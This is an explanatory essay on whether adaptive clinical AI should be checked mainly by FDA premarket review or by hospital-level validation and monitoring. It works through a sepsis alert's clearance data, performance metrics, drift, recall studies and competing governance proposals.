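# Hospital-Level Accountability and Premarket Approval for Adaptive Clinical AI

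## Adaptive clinical AI and the two places it can be checked

Clinical AI is software that uses a model fitted to past patients' records to help diagnose or predict illness or guide treatment. It is adaptive if the model's parameters, alert thresholds or software version change after it enters patient care. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. Patients and clinical practice change over time, so for both kinds of model, a test on one date is weak evidence about performance a year later.

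Such tests can take place before sale or at the site where the model is used. In upstream approval, a regulator examines the model before sale, using evidence from the manufacturer (the party that develops or sells it), and grants or refuses permission to sell it. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The site, also called the deployer, is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses the model on patients. In local validation, a site tests the model on its own patients, either before use or repeatedly during use. Postmarket monitoring means measuring performance and harms once the model is in use, whether the manufacturer, the site or a third party does it. Site-level accountability means that a named party at the site must test the model, monitor it and stop it if necessary, and is answerable for doing so.

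### A sepsis alert, from developer to patient

Sepsis is the body's overwhelming reaction to infection, and it can cause organ failure and death. Early treatment helps, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a sepsis warning system that the company Bayesian Health commercialised, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. In a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Patients whose clinicians respond quickly may differ from other patients in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole difference in deaths.

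The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the product on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2026), the software reads 115 items in the electronic health record, including vital signs, laboratory results and the patient's complaint on arrival. It makes a new prediction within an hour of new data and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag when the prediction is above a threshold.

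Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced in September 2025, seven months before the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software, that thirteen of its hospitals were already using it. MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were using sepsis tools without FDA review, although final FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that gives a risk score as a medical device. A pilot at Cleveland Clinic's Fairview hospital covered more than 3,330 patients. Compared with older rule-based alerts, the new software produced a tenth as many false alerts and identified 46% more cases. These gains are large, but the comparator was weak and Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health.

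At the bedside, a nurse or physician sees the flag, looks at the factors behind it and decides what to do. The labelling forbids basing a diagnosis on the flag alone, so the patient benefits only if someone acts on it correctly.

### The FDA's three routes and the software outside them

Bayesian Health used the commonest of three routes to the US market:

- **510(k):** the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, the predicate.
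- **De Novo:** the FDA classifies a new kind of device, of low to moderate risk, that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval:** the FDA reviews the highest-risk devices, typically on independent clinical evidence.

Roughly 97% of AI devices reach the market through 510(k), according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

The predicate for the Bayesian Health flag was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA (2024) had authorised through De Novo two years earlier. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction, from up to 22 inputs, about a patient in whom a physician already suspects sepsis, whereas the Bayesian Health flag monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Bayesian Health argued that these differences did not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found the products equivalent.

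The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, covering decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs. It includes 42 authorisations from the two decades to 2015 and 335 from 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total and reports that none of the devices used generative AI as of September. Being on the list does not prove that a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission.

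The FDA says the list is not exhaustive. A larger omission is software the agency never reviews. Some clinical software does not legally count as a medical device (non-device software), and hospitals also build their own models. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, the company founder Michael Craige points out that generative assistants also often fall outside FDA jurisdiction. The FDA is still developing rules for generative products that do count as devices, and in August 2026 it asked for public comment on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). For software outside the FDA's jurisdiction, the site may be the only place where anyone independent of the developer checks the model.

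### Reading the test results

The FDA's evidence on the Bayesian Health flag came from 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first screened out the clearly negative cases. Physicians then reviewed the records of the rest and found sepsis in 233.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 185 | 48 | 233 |
| No sepsis | 784 | 6,715 | 7,499 |

A sepsis case counted as caught only if a flag came within 24 hours of onset, so the 48 misses may include patients whose flag came outside that window.

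Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 185 of 233, or 79.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, here 6,715 of 7,499, or 89.5%. (The FDA calls these positive and negative percent agreement because the reference standard is a judgement from records.) The study's preset target was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures, but for sensitivity it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on the totality of its performance, according to the summary.

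Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right. The software raised 1,895 flags during the study, and 221 of them fell within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, which gives 11.7%. Staff would have seen between seven and eight false flags for each true one. This measure depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

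With the study's sensitivity and specificity, and sepsis in 3% of encounters, about 19% of flagged encounters are true cases. (The share of individual flags that are correct is lower because one patient can set off several.) On a ward where 15% of patients have sepsis, the share of flagged encounters that are true cases rises to 57%, so the nurses there have far better reason to trust the same software.

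Sensitivity and specificity also shift with the alert threshold. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ImmunoScore's AUC was 0.81 or 0.84 in a test on 746 patients at three sites, depending on the rule for settling disagreement among the reviewing physicians, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. Of a hundred patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20% risk, about twenty should have the condition. If an update halved every predicted risk, the ranking of patients and hence the AUC would stay the same, but the predictions would be badly calibrated and many patients would drop below the alert threshold.

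In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) retrained a sepsis model ten times on public data and deliberately corrupted the data for the last round. Sensitivity fell from 72% at the start to 43%, while the AUC only fell from 0.922 to 0.912. Anyone checking the AUC alone would have passed a model that missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

### Three ways in which behaviour changes

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), from the FDA's research office, distinguishes two ways an adaptive model can learn from new data. A continually learning model updates with each case or task it processes. Other models retrain in separate steps, each producing a version that someone can test before it is used on patients. Retraining does not always help. In the experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, sensitivity on a fixed group of held-out patients fell from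 74–75% in the rounds trained on one hospital's data to 70% when records from a second hospital were added.

Continuous self-updating remains rare among authorised devices. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, and another 2026 review, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, calls most deployed medical AI effectively locked. These are expert characterisations, not counts, but rules in China and the EU are consistent with them. China does not allow a device to learn while in clinical use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. EU device law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, which may push manufacturers to lock them, as *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes. Delayed feedback is a practical obstacle too. Lee, Choi and colleagues, in *Co-Lifecycle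 Governance for Learning Medical AI*, point to the delay before a definitive diagnosis or outcome is known, and a model cannot learn from a case until that result arrives, which may be weeks later.

Retraining normally reaches a hospital when the vendor releases a new version, which may also change a threshold, an input or the surrounding software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the developer of Fibresolve, a locked model for diagnosing a scarring lung disease, retrained it and had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity again. The developer did this under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes and methods for testing them that the FDA authorises together with the device. By IntuitionLabs' figures, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. That 10%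 understates how often software changes, because manufacturers can make smaller changes without a plan or a new submission if they document them. The Bayesian Health flag has no authorised plan.

**The model stays fixed while its surroundings change.** Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that can alter a model's performance. It can happen when a laboratory buys a new analyser, a hospital takes over another's patients, or physicians start giving antibiotics earlier. Every locked model is exposed to it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, cite models for predicting acute kidney injury whose calibration drifted in use. Nobody knows how often drift happens across authorised devices, partly because gradual decline does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's adverse-event database. A locked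 model that drifts has not itself changed, so there is no new version to review. It is therefore clearer not to call it adaptive, though some authors do.

Updates and drift can mask each other when a manufacturer renews the model and its test data together. Burgon and colleagues give a toy case in which version 0 scores 0.6 on the old data and version 1 scores 0.8 on the new. Their remedy is to run the old version on the new data as well. With S(M|D) for the score of model M on data D, the apparent gain splits in two:

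$$S(M_1|D_1)-S(M_0|D_0)=[S(M_1|D_1)-S(M_0|D_1)]+[S(M_0|D_1)-S(M_0|D_0)]$$

The first bracket, called learning, is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of the new data. In the toy case, the old version also scores 0.8 on the new data, so learning is zero and the update did not improve the score. The calculation requires both versions of the model, which the manufacturer has, and a sample of current patients, who are at the hospital.

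### Four questions inside one

The debate over how much an adaptive clinical model's safety depends on checks at the hospital, and how much on premarket approval, often treats four separate questions as one.

Hospitals supply the evidence under either arrangement. Four of them provided the records the FDA used to judge the sepsis flag, and Fairview provided the pilot data. Even after sale, the duty to gather evidence can fall on the manufacturer rather than the hospital. The FDA's conditions for sepsis software require the manufacturer to keep measuring performance in real-world use and to tell users the results.

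The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device. The hospital decides whether to switch it on and for which patients, and a clinician decides what to do about each flag. Cleveland Clinic made its decision before the FDA did.

A manufacturer pays for a premarket submission, at least at first, while a hospital that runs its own tests needs the staff and data to do so. Clearance opens the way to Medicare and Medicaid payment for the sepsis tool, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026), but that payment is for using the tool, not testing it. In January 2026 the US health department proposed to drop a requirement that developers of certified health-record software disclose 31 facts about how they built, tested and maintain each AI tool. Craige argues that this would leave buyers to find out this information themselves.

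US courts decide who is liable for harm case by case, whereas EU law places statutory duties and presumptions of defect on manufacturers, according to a comparison of the two systems by Lee, Choi and colleagues. Liability need not fall on whoever tests the model, so a hospital could test a model carefully and carry no special liability for it, or be liable for a model it had no means of testing.

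An FDA decision of April 2026 shows why the separation matters. The agency refused to exempt certain radiology AI devices from premarket notification and rejected proposals to rely on manufacturer-led postmarket plans instead, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring. Manufacturers would have led the checks after sale as well as those before it, so the change would not by itself have given hospitals any new duty to test, money for testing or power to stop a device.

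## The arguments for local oversight and for central approval

*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (Panch, Duralde and colleagues, 2022) argues that local health systems should oversee most clinical AI and that national regulators should handle only the riskiest uses. It gives four reasons why a central regulator could not oversee every use.

### Why one regulator might not keep up

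An algorithm is much easier to develop than a drug or a physical device, so Panch and colleagues expected a very large number of them. They extended the FDA's count of AI devices for 2014 to 2020 along a straight line, which gave 185 submissions in 2025 and 274 in 2030, and warned that this was probably too low. The FDA's list has 335 authorisations from 2025, already more than the projection for 2030. But the FDA did authorise these devices, so the count alone does not show that central review has failed. Showing that would require evidence that reviews became slower or less thorough as the numbers grew.

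The volume of reviews is a bigger problem if hospitals adapt models to their own patients, which Panch and colleagues expect them to do routinely. If 100 hospitals each adapted all 335 devices, there would be 33,500 versions, too many for any agency to review individually.

Models should change when the underlying data change, which adds to the workload. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Nicholson Price, 2026) reports that the FDA has not yet authorised any system that changes its own parameters automatically, so for now the extra work comes from manufacturers' new versions. The agency can avoid some of this work by authorising a predetermined change control plan for the manufacturer's changes, but a hospital's patient population may still change.

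The third reason is that many clinical algorithms pick up correlations without establishing causes, so nobody can be sure in advance where they will fail. Price's *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022) describes a tool for finding pneumonia on X-rays that did badly at a second hospital because it had been relying on clues about the X-ray procedure. Someone who saw results only from the first hospital might well have approved it. But the example supports testing at several hospitals before sale at least as much as it supports having every hospital run its own test.

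Of the four, local context is the hardest to address by giving the regulator more money. Staffing, workflow and equipment affect what a tool does for patients, and a regulator that examines the device in isolation cannot assess them. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the journal JAMA, also found that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. A larger FDA could process more submissions, but it still could not tell from a manufacturer's file whether the night staff on a particular ward will respond to an alert.

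Panch and colleagues would leave central regulators in charge of fully automated inference with no clinician review, tools with a high potential for harm, and tools designed for use on a national scale, such as in a screening programme. They do not make clear whether the first two conditions must hold together. Who would oversee a tool like the Bayesian Health sepsis flag depends on the answer. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so the flag needs central approval if a high potential for harm is enough. If the tool must also be fully automated, the hospital would oversee the flag, because a nurse or physician looks at it before anyone acts.

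That distinction relies on clinicians, who are a weak safeguard. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes a growing body of research that finds physicians and other providers poorly prepared to oversee AI. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price explained that many clinicians lack the time to double-check and that people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. If so, having a clinician see a tool's output does not make the tool safe enough to skip central review. The same problem affects hospital oversight. Price argues that central and local governance both end up relying on the clinician at the point of care, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*.

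### Clinical knowledge or a product

Panch and colleagues also have a more basic objection to product regulation. They regard clinical AI as "encoded clinical knowledge", meaning the knowledge that any practising clinician is assumed to have. Governments do not regulate the practice of medicine as they regulate drugs and devices, so Panch and colleagues argue that the same knowledge should not come under product rules merely because it is written into software. They add that clinicians will decide which patients an algorithm might help.

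The comparison with doctors can also support central approval. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that hospitals do not assess every physician's competence from scratch. Their staff committees rely on state licensing agencies, and no such agency exists for AI. Price counts the oversight of physicians as an area where local governance is normal. Both descriptions are accurate, since a doctor needs a state licence and then works under a hospital's supervision. The analogy therefore supports two layers of oversight, but it does not show which should do more.

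In JAMA in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a way to license clinical AI. Their proposal covers autonomous systems that plan and carry out clinical tasks without human supervision, so it would not apply to a sepsis flag. As Bergman described it to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, much like a new doctor in residency. After that, a new federal office would license it for a defined set of tasks in that setting, and the licence would need renewal every year or two. Bergman nonetheless calls local validation non-negotiable and wants the institution that deploys the system to carry real responsibility.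 Like Panch and colleagues, he treats AI like a clinician, and he concludes that it should have a federal licence.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, starts from the opposite position and argues that product liability law, modelled on its role for FDA-regulated medical products, can handle software that learns and changes. A model is plainly a product in one respect, because it exists in identical copies. A faulty version can reach every customer at once, but the manufacturer can also correct or withdraw every copy, which nobody can do with a mistaken belief shared by thousands of doctors.

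Medical AI is also less like a product than a pill is. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that doctors can largely characterise in advance how people will differ in response to aspirin or a statin. The performance of medical AI depends much more on how a hospital implements it. For the sepsis flag, the code and the alert threshold look like a product, while deciding who answers the alert, and how quickly, looks like medical practice. Dividing the oversight along those lines seems more useful than choosing one label for the whole system.

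### What hospitals would need

Panch and colleagues list five things that their scheme requires:

- A new medical specialty of clinical AI, with ultimate accountability for deploying it. A separate body would oversee local changes to models, much as ethics boards oversee research.
- An accountability framework. Clinicians need to know where they stand if they follow an algorithm's advice, or depart from it, and the patient comes to harm.
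- Open data for checking a developer's results, plus a local benchmark dataset wherever a hospital applies a model to new patients.
- Registries that record which patients had what the paper calls a "dose of AI". Health records usually show who received a drug, but often not whose care involved an algorithm.
- Public engagement, including research on whether patients and clinicians would accept local oversight as equivalent to central certification.

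They say the scheme was not feasible in 2022. They concede that it would move the burden of regulation to clinicians and healthcare organisations without fundamentally changing it. This weakens their argument from volume. If a regulator lacks the staff to review a few hundred products a year, thousands of hospitals reviewing them separately may need far more staff in total.

The United States has already adopted part of the scheme without the preparations. Palmieri and colleagues attribute some of the gap in federal oversight to the FDA's decision to focus enforcement on automated tools that have no physician in the loop. When the FDA does not oversee a tool, the hospital is responsible for it, even if the hospital has no specialist department or registry.

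Price's version of local oversight, which he calls distributed governance, is more cautious. He first asks how well a model is likely to transfer between places. A system that looks for diabetic eye disease through a standard camera should work about equally well in Boston and in Alabama, so central review suits it. A model that predicts how many patients a hospital will admit may be useless anywhere else. Models for sepsis and for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, have proved hard to move between hospitals. Sometimes it is hard to tell beforehand whether a model will transfer. Skin colour greatly affects the performance of a tool for spotting skin cancer, and image collections from different places include very different patients, even though such a tool seems as though it should work everywhere.

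Price examined local governance at three academic medical centres. At Duke, clinical leaders define a model's goals and set targets relative to current practice. The team validates the model on past data and then on current data. Next, the model runs in the background of the records system, where a small group of testers can see its results but may not use them to alter care. If it passes, it goes through a prospective study before Duke can consider it for routine use. The University of Michigan gives the job to a committee and runs models in the background for at least six months. New York University's medical centre has an in-house team. These cases show that a rich hospital can set up such a process. They provide little evidence of how often the process catches a bad model, and Price's information on the Duke and Michigan programmes comes mainly from interviews with two people who worked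 on them and later became his co-authors.

Price does not think other hospitals can simply copy these three, and he calls relying on each site to create its own governance "a recipe for failure". He proposes two kinds of help. The first is to reduce the hospital's work. The FDA could establish that a tool works in principle and leave only the last step of validation to the hospital, or an organisation such as OCHIN, which vets AI products for its members, could do some of the checking. The second is to build hospitals' capacity with monitoring software, representative datasets and ready-made procedures. He wants the procedures to specify which steps a hospital with few resources can skip and which are so essential that it should not use the model without them.

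In *Enabling collaborative governance of medical AI*, Price, Sendak, Balu and colleagues (2023) describe this arrangement as collaborative, with health systems carrying out the local tasks and central regulators supporting them. Funding is still the weak point. Price wrote in 2026 that insurers rarely pay for the infrastructure that continuous monitoring needs, so poorer health systems may be unable to monitor and richer ones may have no incentive to. He suggests that Medicare and Medicaid could make payment for using AI conditional on sharing performance data. This version of local oversight depends on central standards and funding, so Price's position is fairly close to that of the supporters of upstream approval.

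### The case for upstream approval

Evidence gathered once can serve every hospital. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance asking each hospital to validate and monitor its own models. In response, Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of organisations should all do this work independently when much of it could be "done once authoritatively". Cohen calls it a waste to repeat an evaluation in many places without sharing the results.

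The size of the waste depends on how much of the evidence transfers. Suppose that *n* hospitals use a model, that *F* is the cost of tests whose results hold everywhere, and that *L* is the cost of tests that are informative only about one hospital. If every hospital works alone, the total is *n*(*F* + *L*). If they share the common part, it is *F* + *nL*, so the saving is

$$n(F+L)-(F+nL)=(n-1)F$$

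In a hypothetical example, 100 hospitals each spend $60,000 on the common part of an evaluation and $30,000 on the local part, for a total of $9 million. Doing the common part once, centrally, would reduce the total to about $3.1 million. The hospitals would still spend $3 million on local testing, however good the central review was.

The available cost figures are poor. Cohen has heard from people at major hospital systems that vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, put the cost of implementing one model at one institution at nearly $220,000, citing a 2017 estimate by their own team at Duke. The comment also gives a cost of nearly $40 million for all US hospitals, but at $220,000 each that would cover only about 180 of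 them. Price cites the Duke estimate as $90,000 to validate a kidney model and fit it into local workflow, against more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. None of these figures separates costs common to all hospitals from local ones, so they don't show how much central testing would save.

Incentives are also a problem. A hospital that tests a model pays the full cost, while other hospitals could use much of what it learns for free. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Price observes that hospitals get no particular benefit from sharing their findings, but he expects them to keep working out what helps their own patients. The shortage may therefore be worse for published results than for testing itself.

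**A hospital that tests its own AI tool is judging its own decision to use it.** It has paid for the software, trained its staff and perhaps announced the launch. It may also have built the model or hold a stake in the company, as Cleveland Clinic does in Bayesian Health. The 2023 article on collaborative governance discloses that Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu, who both work on AI at Duke, co-invented intellectual property that Duke has licensed to companies, and that Sendak holds equity in one of them. Such interests don't show that anyone's results are wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to check the results. Panch and colleagues accept this when they call for an oversight body separate from the hospital's AI department.

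The conflict of interest remains under premarket approval, because the manufacturer supplies the evidence and has more at stake than any hospital. Lunde, who found only three cleared AI devices with studies of patient outcomes, argues that investors in AI startups care far more about FDA clearance than about evidence of clinical benefit. But the FDA does add a reviewer who does not profit from the sale, which a hospital's internal test may lack.

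*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that an institution's permission to use a clinical AI tool does not make its use publicly justified, because the people affected are not fully represented when regulators, professions and hospitals approve it. Better evidence would not resolve this objection, which applies to a federal agency as well as to a hospital committee.

**Patients should not get less protection because they live near a small hospital.** Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect a small community hospital to buy off-the-shelf software and trust the vendor's assurances. Its patients would then be exposed to unchecked tools. If the rules require thorough local testing, Cohen expects many hospitals to find it infeasible, and access to helpful AI would then depend on whether a patient lives near a large academic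 centre.

Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reports that Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, told a conference that a hospital has to validate its AI where it is used to know whether it works. But he said he did not know of a single US health system capable of doing so. That is one official's impression, and Duke or Michigan might dispute it. In *The Wild West of Medicine*, a study of hospital AI governance, participants who do this work locally also recommended centralised approaches to performance monitoring.

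Central review can also harm patients. Cohen, who favours more centralisation, warns that top-down regulation may be too slow for some forms of progress, and that the FDA's process would be too expensive for many tools. The FDA took almost fourteen months to clear the Bayesian Health flag. If the software saves lives, that delay harmed patients at hospitals that waited for clearance, but if it had turned out to be harmful, it would have hurt patients at the hospitals that did not wait.

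**Only the manufacturer can properly inspect or repair most models.** PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* notes that vendors may hold the system logs, performance data and training details, while the hospital is expected to explain what went wrong. A hospital can count missed cases, change who responds to alerts or switch the tool off, but it usually cannot retrain a vendor's model. A manufacturer's repair can also reach every customer, whereas a hospital's workaround helps only its own patients. However, many faults appear only after sale, and the manufacturer may not learn of them until a hospital measures them. This argument therefore supports a continuing duty on manufacturers more than a single review before sale.

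### From local evidence to local responsibility

The main argument for local oversight is that the same model performs differently in different places, so someone has to collect evidence at the hospital, or at hospitals sufficiently like it. Claims that the hospital should also decide, pay or be liable each need a further premise.

A central body can decide on local evidence. The FDA did so with the sepsis flag, and the licence that Bergman and his co-authors propose would apply to a particular setting. An argument for giving the decision to the hospital must also show that the hospital is better informed or quicker. This is plausible for stopping a failing model, because staff can switch off an alert the same day, while an agency would first have to hear about the problem. It is much less plausible for allowing a new model into use, at least at a small hospital that has seen only the vendor's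 figures.

Where a test takes place does not determine who should pay for it. Bergman would fund his federal office through fees on developers, and Price would use public insurance payments. A hospital should arguably pay for the local part of the evidence because its own patients benefit from it, but other hospitals benefit from the rest.

The case for hospital liability comes closest to following from variation in performance between places, but it also depends on what the hospital is able to know and do. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, cite this variation as one reason why existing legal doctrines work badly, and propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their walls, provided the hospital has access to the information it needs to adapt and monitor the system. If the developer keeps that information secret, they argue, liability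 should shift to the developer.

According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The same four conditions are a reasonable test for a hospital. A hospital that has the authority to switch a model off, but no data on how the model is performing, cannot meet its responsibility for oversight.

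The argument for central approval has similar gaps. If repeated testing is wasteful, hospitals should share results, but a consortium or a private laboratory could organise that without federal premarket approval. Palmieri and colleagues discuss a proposed network of such laboratories and the worry that a group dominated by industry would entrench the largest vendors. A test done elsewhere may be the best evidence available to small hospitals that cannot test a model themselves, but it does not necessarily protect their patients.

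### Evidence that would favour each side

Most of the disagreement turns on facts that researchers could establish.

| Question | Would favour local oversight | Would favour upstream approval |
|---|---|---|
| Do results transfer between hospitals? | Cleared models often fail at particular hospitals, in ways that earlier tests elsewhere did not predict | Tests at a varied set of hospitals predict performance at new ones |
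| Where do failures start? | In local patients, data feeds or staff responses | In the model or an update, so that every customer has the same fault |
| Do hospitals act on what they find? | They detect problems early and adjust or stop the model | They seldom test, or keep using models that did badly |
| Can small hospitals test? | Shared software and procedures make testing affordable | Only large academic centres can manage it |
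| Does premarket review screen out bad models? | Reviewed models do no better in use than unreviewed ones | Reviewed models do clearly better |

A study that finds a drop in performance at one hospital is relevant only to the first row. To support local oversight as a policy, it would also have to show that the hospital could have found the drop itself and would have acted on it. Similarly, a large premarket study supports the case for central approval only if its results hold at hospitals that did not take part.

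The answers could also support neither side. If performance varies widely and most hospitals cannot measure it, stricter review before sale would miss the failures, and hospitals could not meet a legal duty to find them. Someone else would then have to run the tests at the hospital, with outside funding.

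## What premarket review tests and what it leaves open

Premarket review can screen out a bad model only if the company's submission contains evidence that would expose it. For nearly all AI devices, that submission is a 510(k).

### Inside a 510(k) submission

Review compares the software with a predicate device, so the standard is relative. The company does not have to show that its software improves on current care, and if the predicate is mediocre, later devices compared with it have a low standard to meet.

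The company then designs the test. It picks the patients, decides how to establish who really had the condition and plans the analysis, and the FDA can object to any of these choices. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports on a letter of 1 April 2026 in which the agency described its experience with computer-aided detection and diagnosis software. Under one product code, the FDA had put every submission that it cleared over several years on hold, each time for reasons that included flaws in the test methods or results. In many cases the company already had authorisation for a similar product. A hold is a demand for better evidence, and the FDA later cleared all of these devices.

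The review of the Bayesian Health sepsis flag took more than twice the median time for traditional 510(k)s decided in the same quarter, which was 170.5 days according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. The FDA's clearance letter refers to a submission dated 27 April 2026, three days before the decision, so the company was probably still revising its file in the last week of the review.

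A reviewer also has discretion over the performance claim. The sepsis flag missed its own target for sensitivity, and the FDA cleared it anyway.

The labelling limits what the company may claim. The sepsis flag, for example, is not for monitoring how patients respond to treatment, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. A nurse might still feel reassured if a treated patient's flag disappeared, and testing the model's accuracy does not measure how often nurses react this way.

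Companies can get clearance without providing much of what a hospital would want to know. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. The accuracy figures in the FDA's summary for the sepsis clearance come from the comparison with physicians' reviews. That comparison was much smaller than the published study of deaths in hospital, to which Medical Device Network credits the clearance. To establish equivalence to the predicate, the company did not have to show that fewer patients died. Companies also do not have to predict how their software will perform at a hospital outside the test.

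### Thin summaries and early recalls

Once the FDA clears a device, hospitals can read a public summary of the evidence. Craige, in The Regulatory Review, cites a 2025 analysis which found that most 510(k) summaries lacked details of study design, sample size and patients' demographics. A hospital with mostly elderly patients often cannot tell from such a summary whether anyone tested the software on similar patients. The testing may still have been adequate, since the FDA reviewer sees more than the summary.

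Craige also reports that fewer than 2% of the more than 1,450 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 had support from randomised trials. This figure overstates the gap in evidence, because checking whether software measures a heart chamber correctly doesn't require a randomised trial. A trial is still the best way to learn whether a sepsis alert saves lives.

Recalls are a rough check on whether thin evidence matters. Lee, Kramer and their co-authors matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024, and used the public summaries to class each device's validation as none, retrospective or prospective. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

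Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that reported it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of those without it would be. The analysis adjusted for clinical specialty, company type and whether the device was cleared before 2020. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

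A second study, Ren, Fraser and Caiani's *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Only 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard of recall (the rate of recalls over time) 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent tests.

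**Neither study shows that more premarket testing would have prevented the recalls.** In the first study, being publicly traded predicted recalls more strongly than missing validation did, with an odds ratio of 5.9. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recall events. Being publicly traded cannot itself make a model fail, so it is probably a proxy for something else, such as the number of units in use or the kind of equipment the company sells, and missing validation could be a proxy too.

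Physical and biochemical hazards accounted for 27 of the recall events, and a test of diagnostic accuracy would not have caught those. Such a test might have caught some of the 109 events that involved diagnostic or measurement errors, but Lee and colleagues give no separate odds ratio for them. Ren and colleagues estimated a higher hazard for devices with reports of incorrect use (3.33, interval 0.97 to 10.71). If that estimate is right, some failures start with users, and testing the model on stored records would miss them.

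Recalls are also a poor measure of failure because a company can recall a product only after someone notices a fault. A model whose missed cases go unnoticed may never appear in the database. The first study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A more informative study would check, for each recall for a diagnostic error, whether a particular premarket test would have exposed the fault.

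Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that lapse if the company doesn't supply confirmatory data. The early recalls are consistent with either proposal, because they may reflect faults that a better test would have found or faults that became visible only in ordinary use.

### Software that no FDA reviewer sees

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions that such software must meet:

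- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from a signal-acquisition system.
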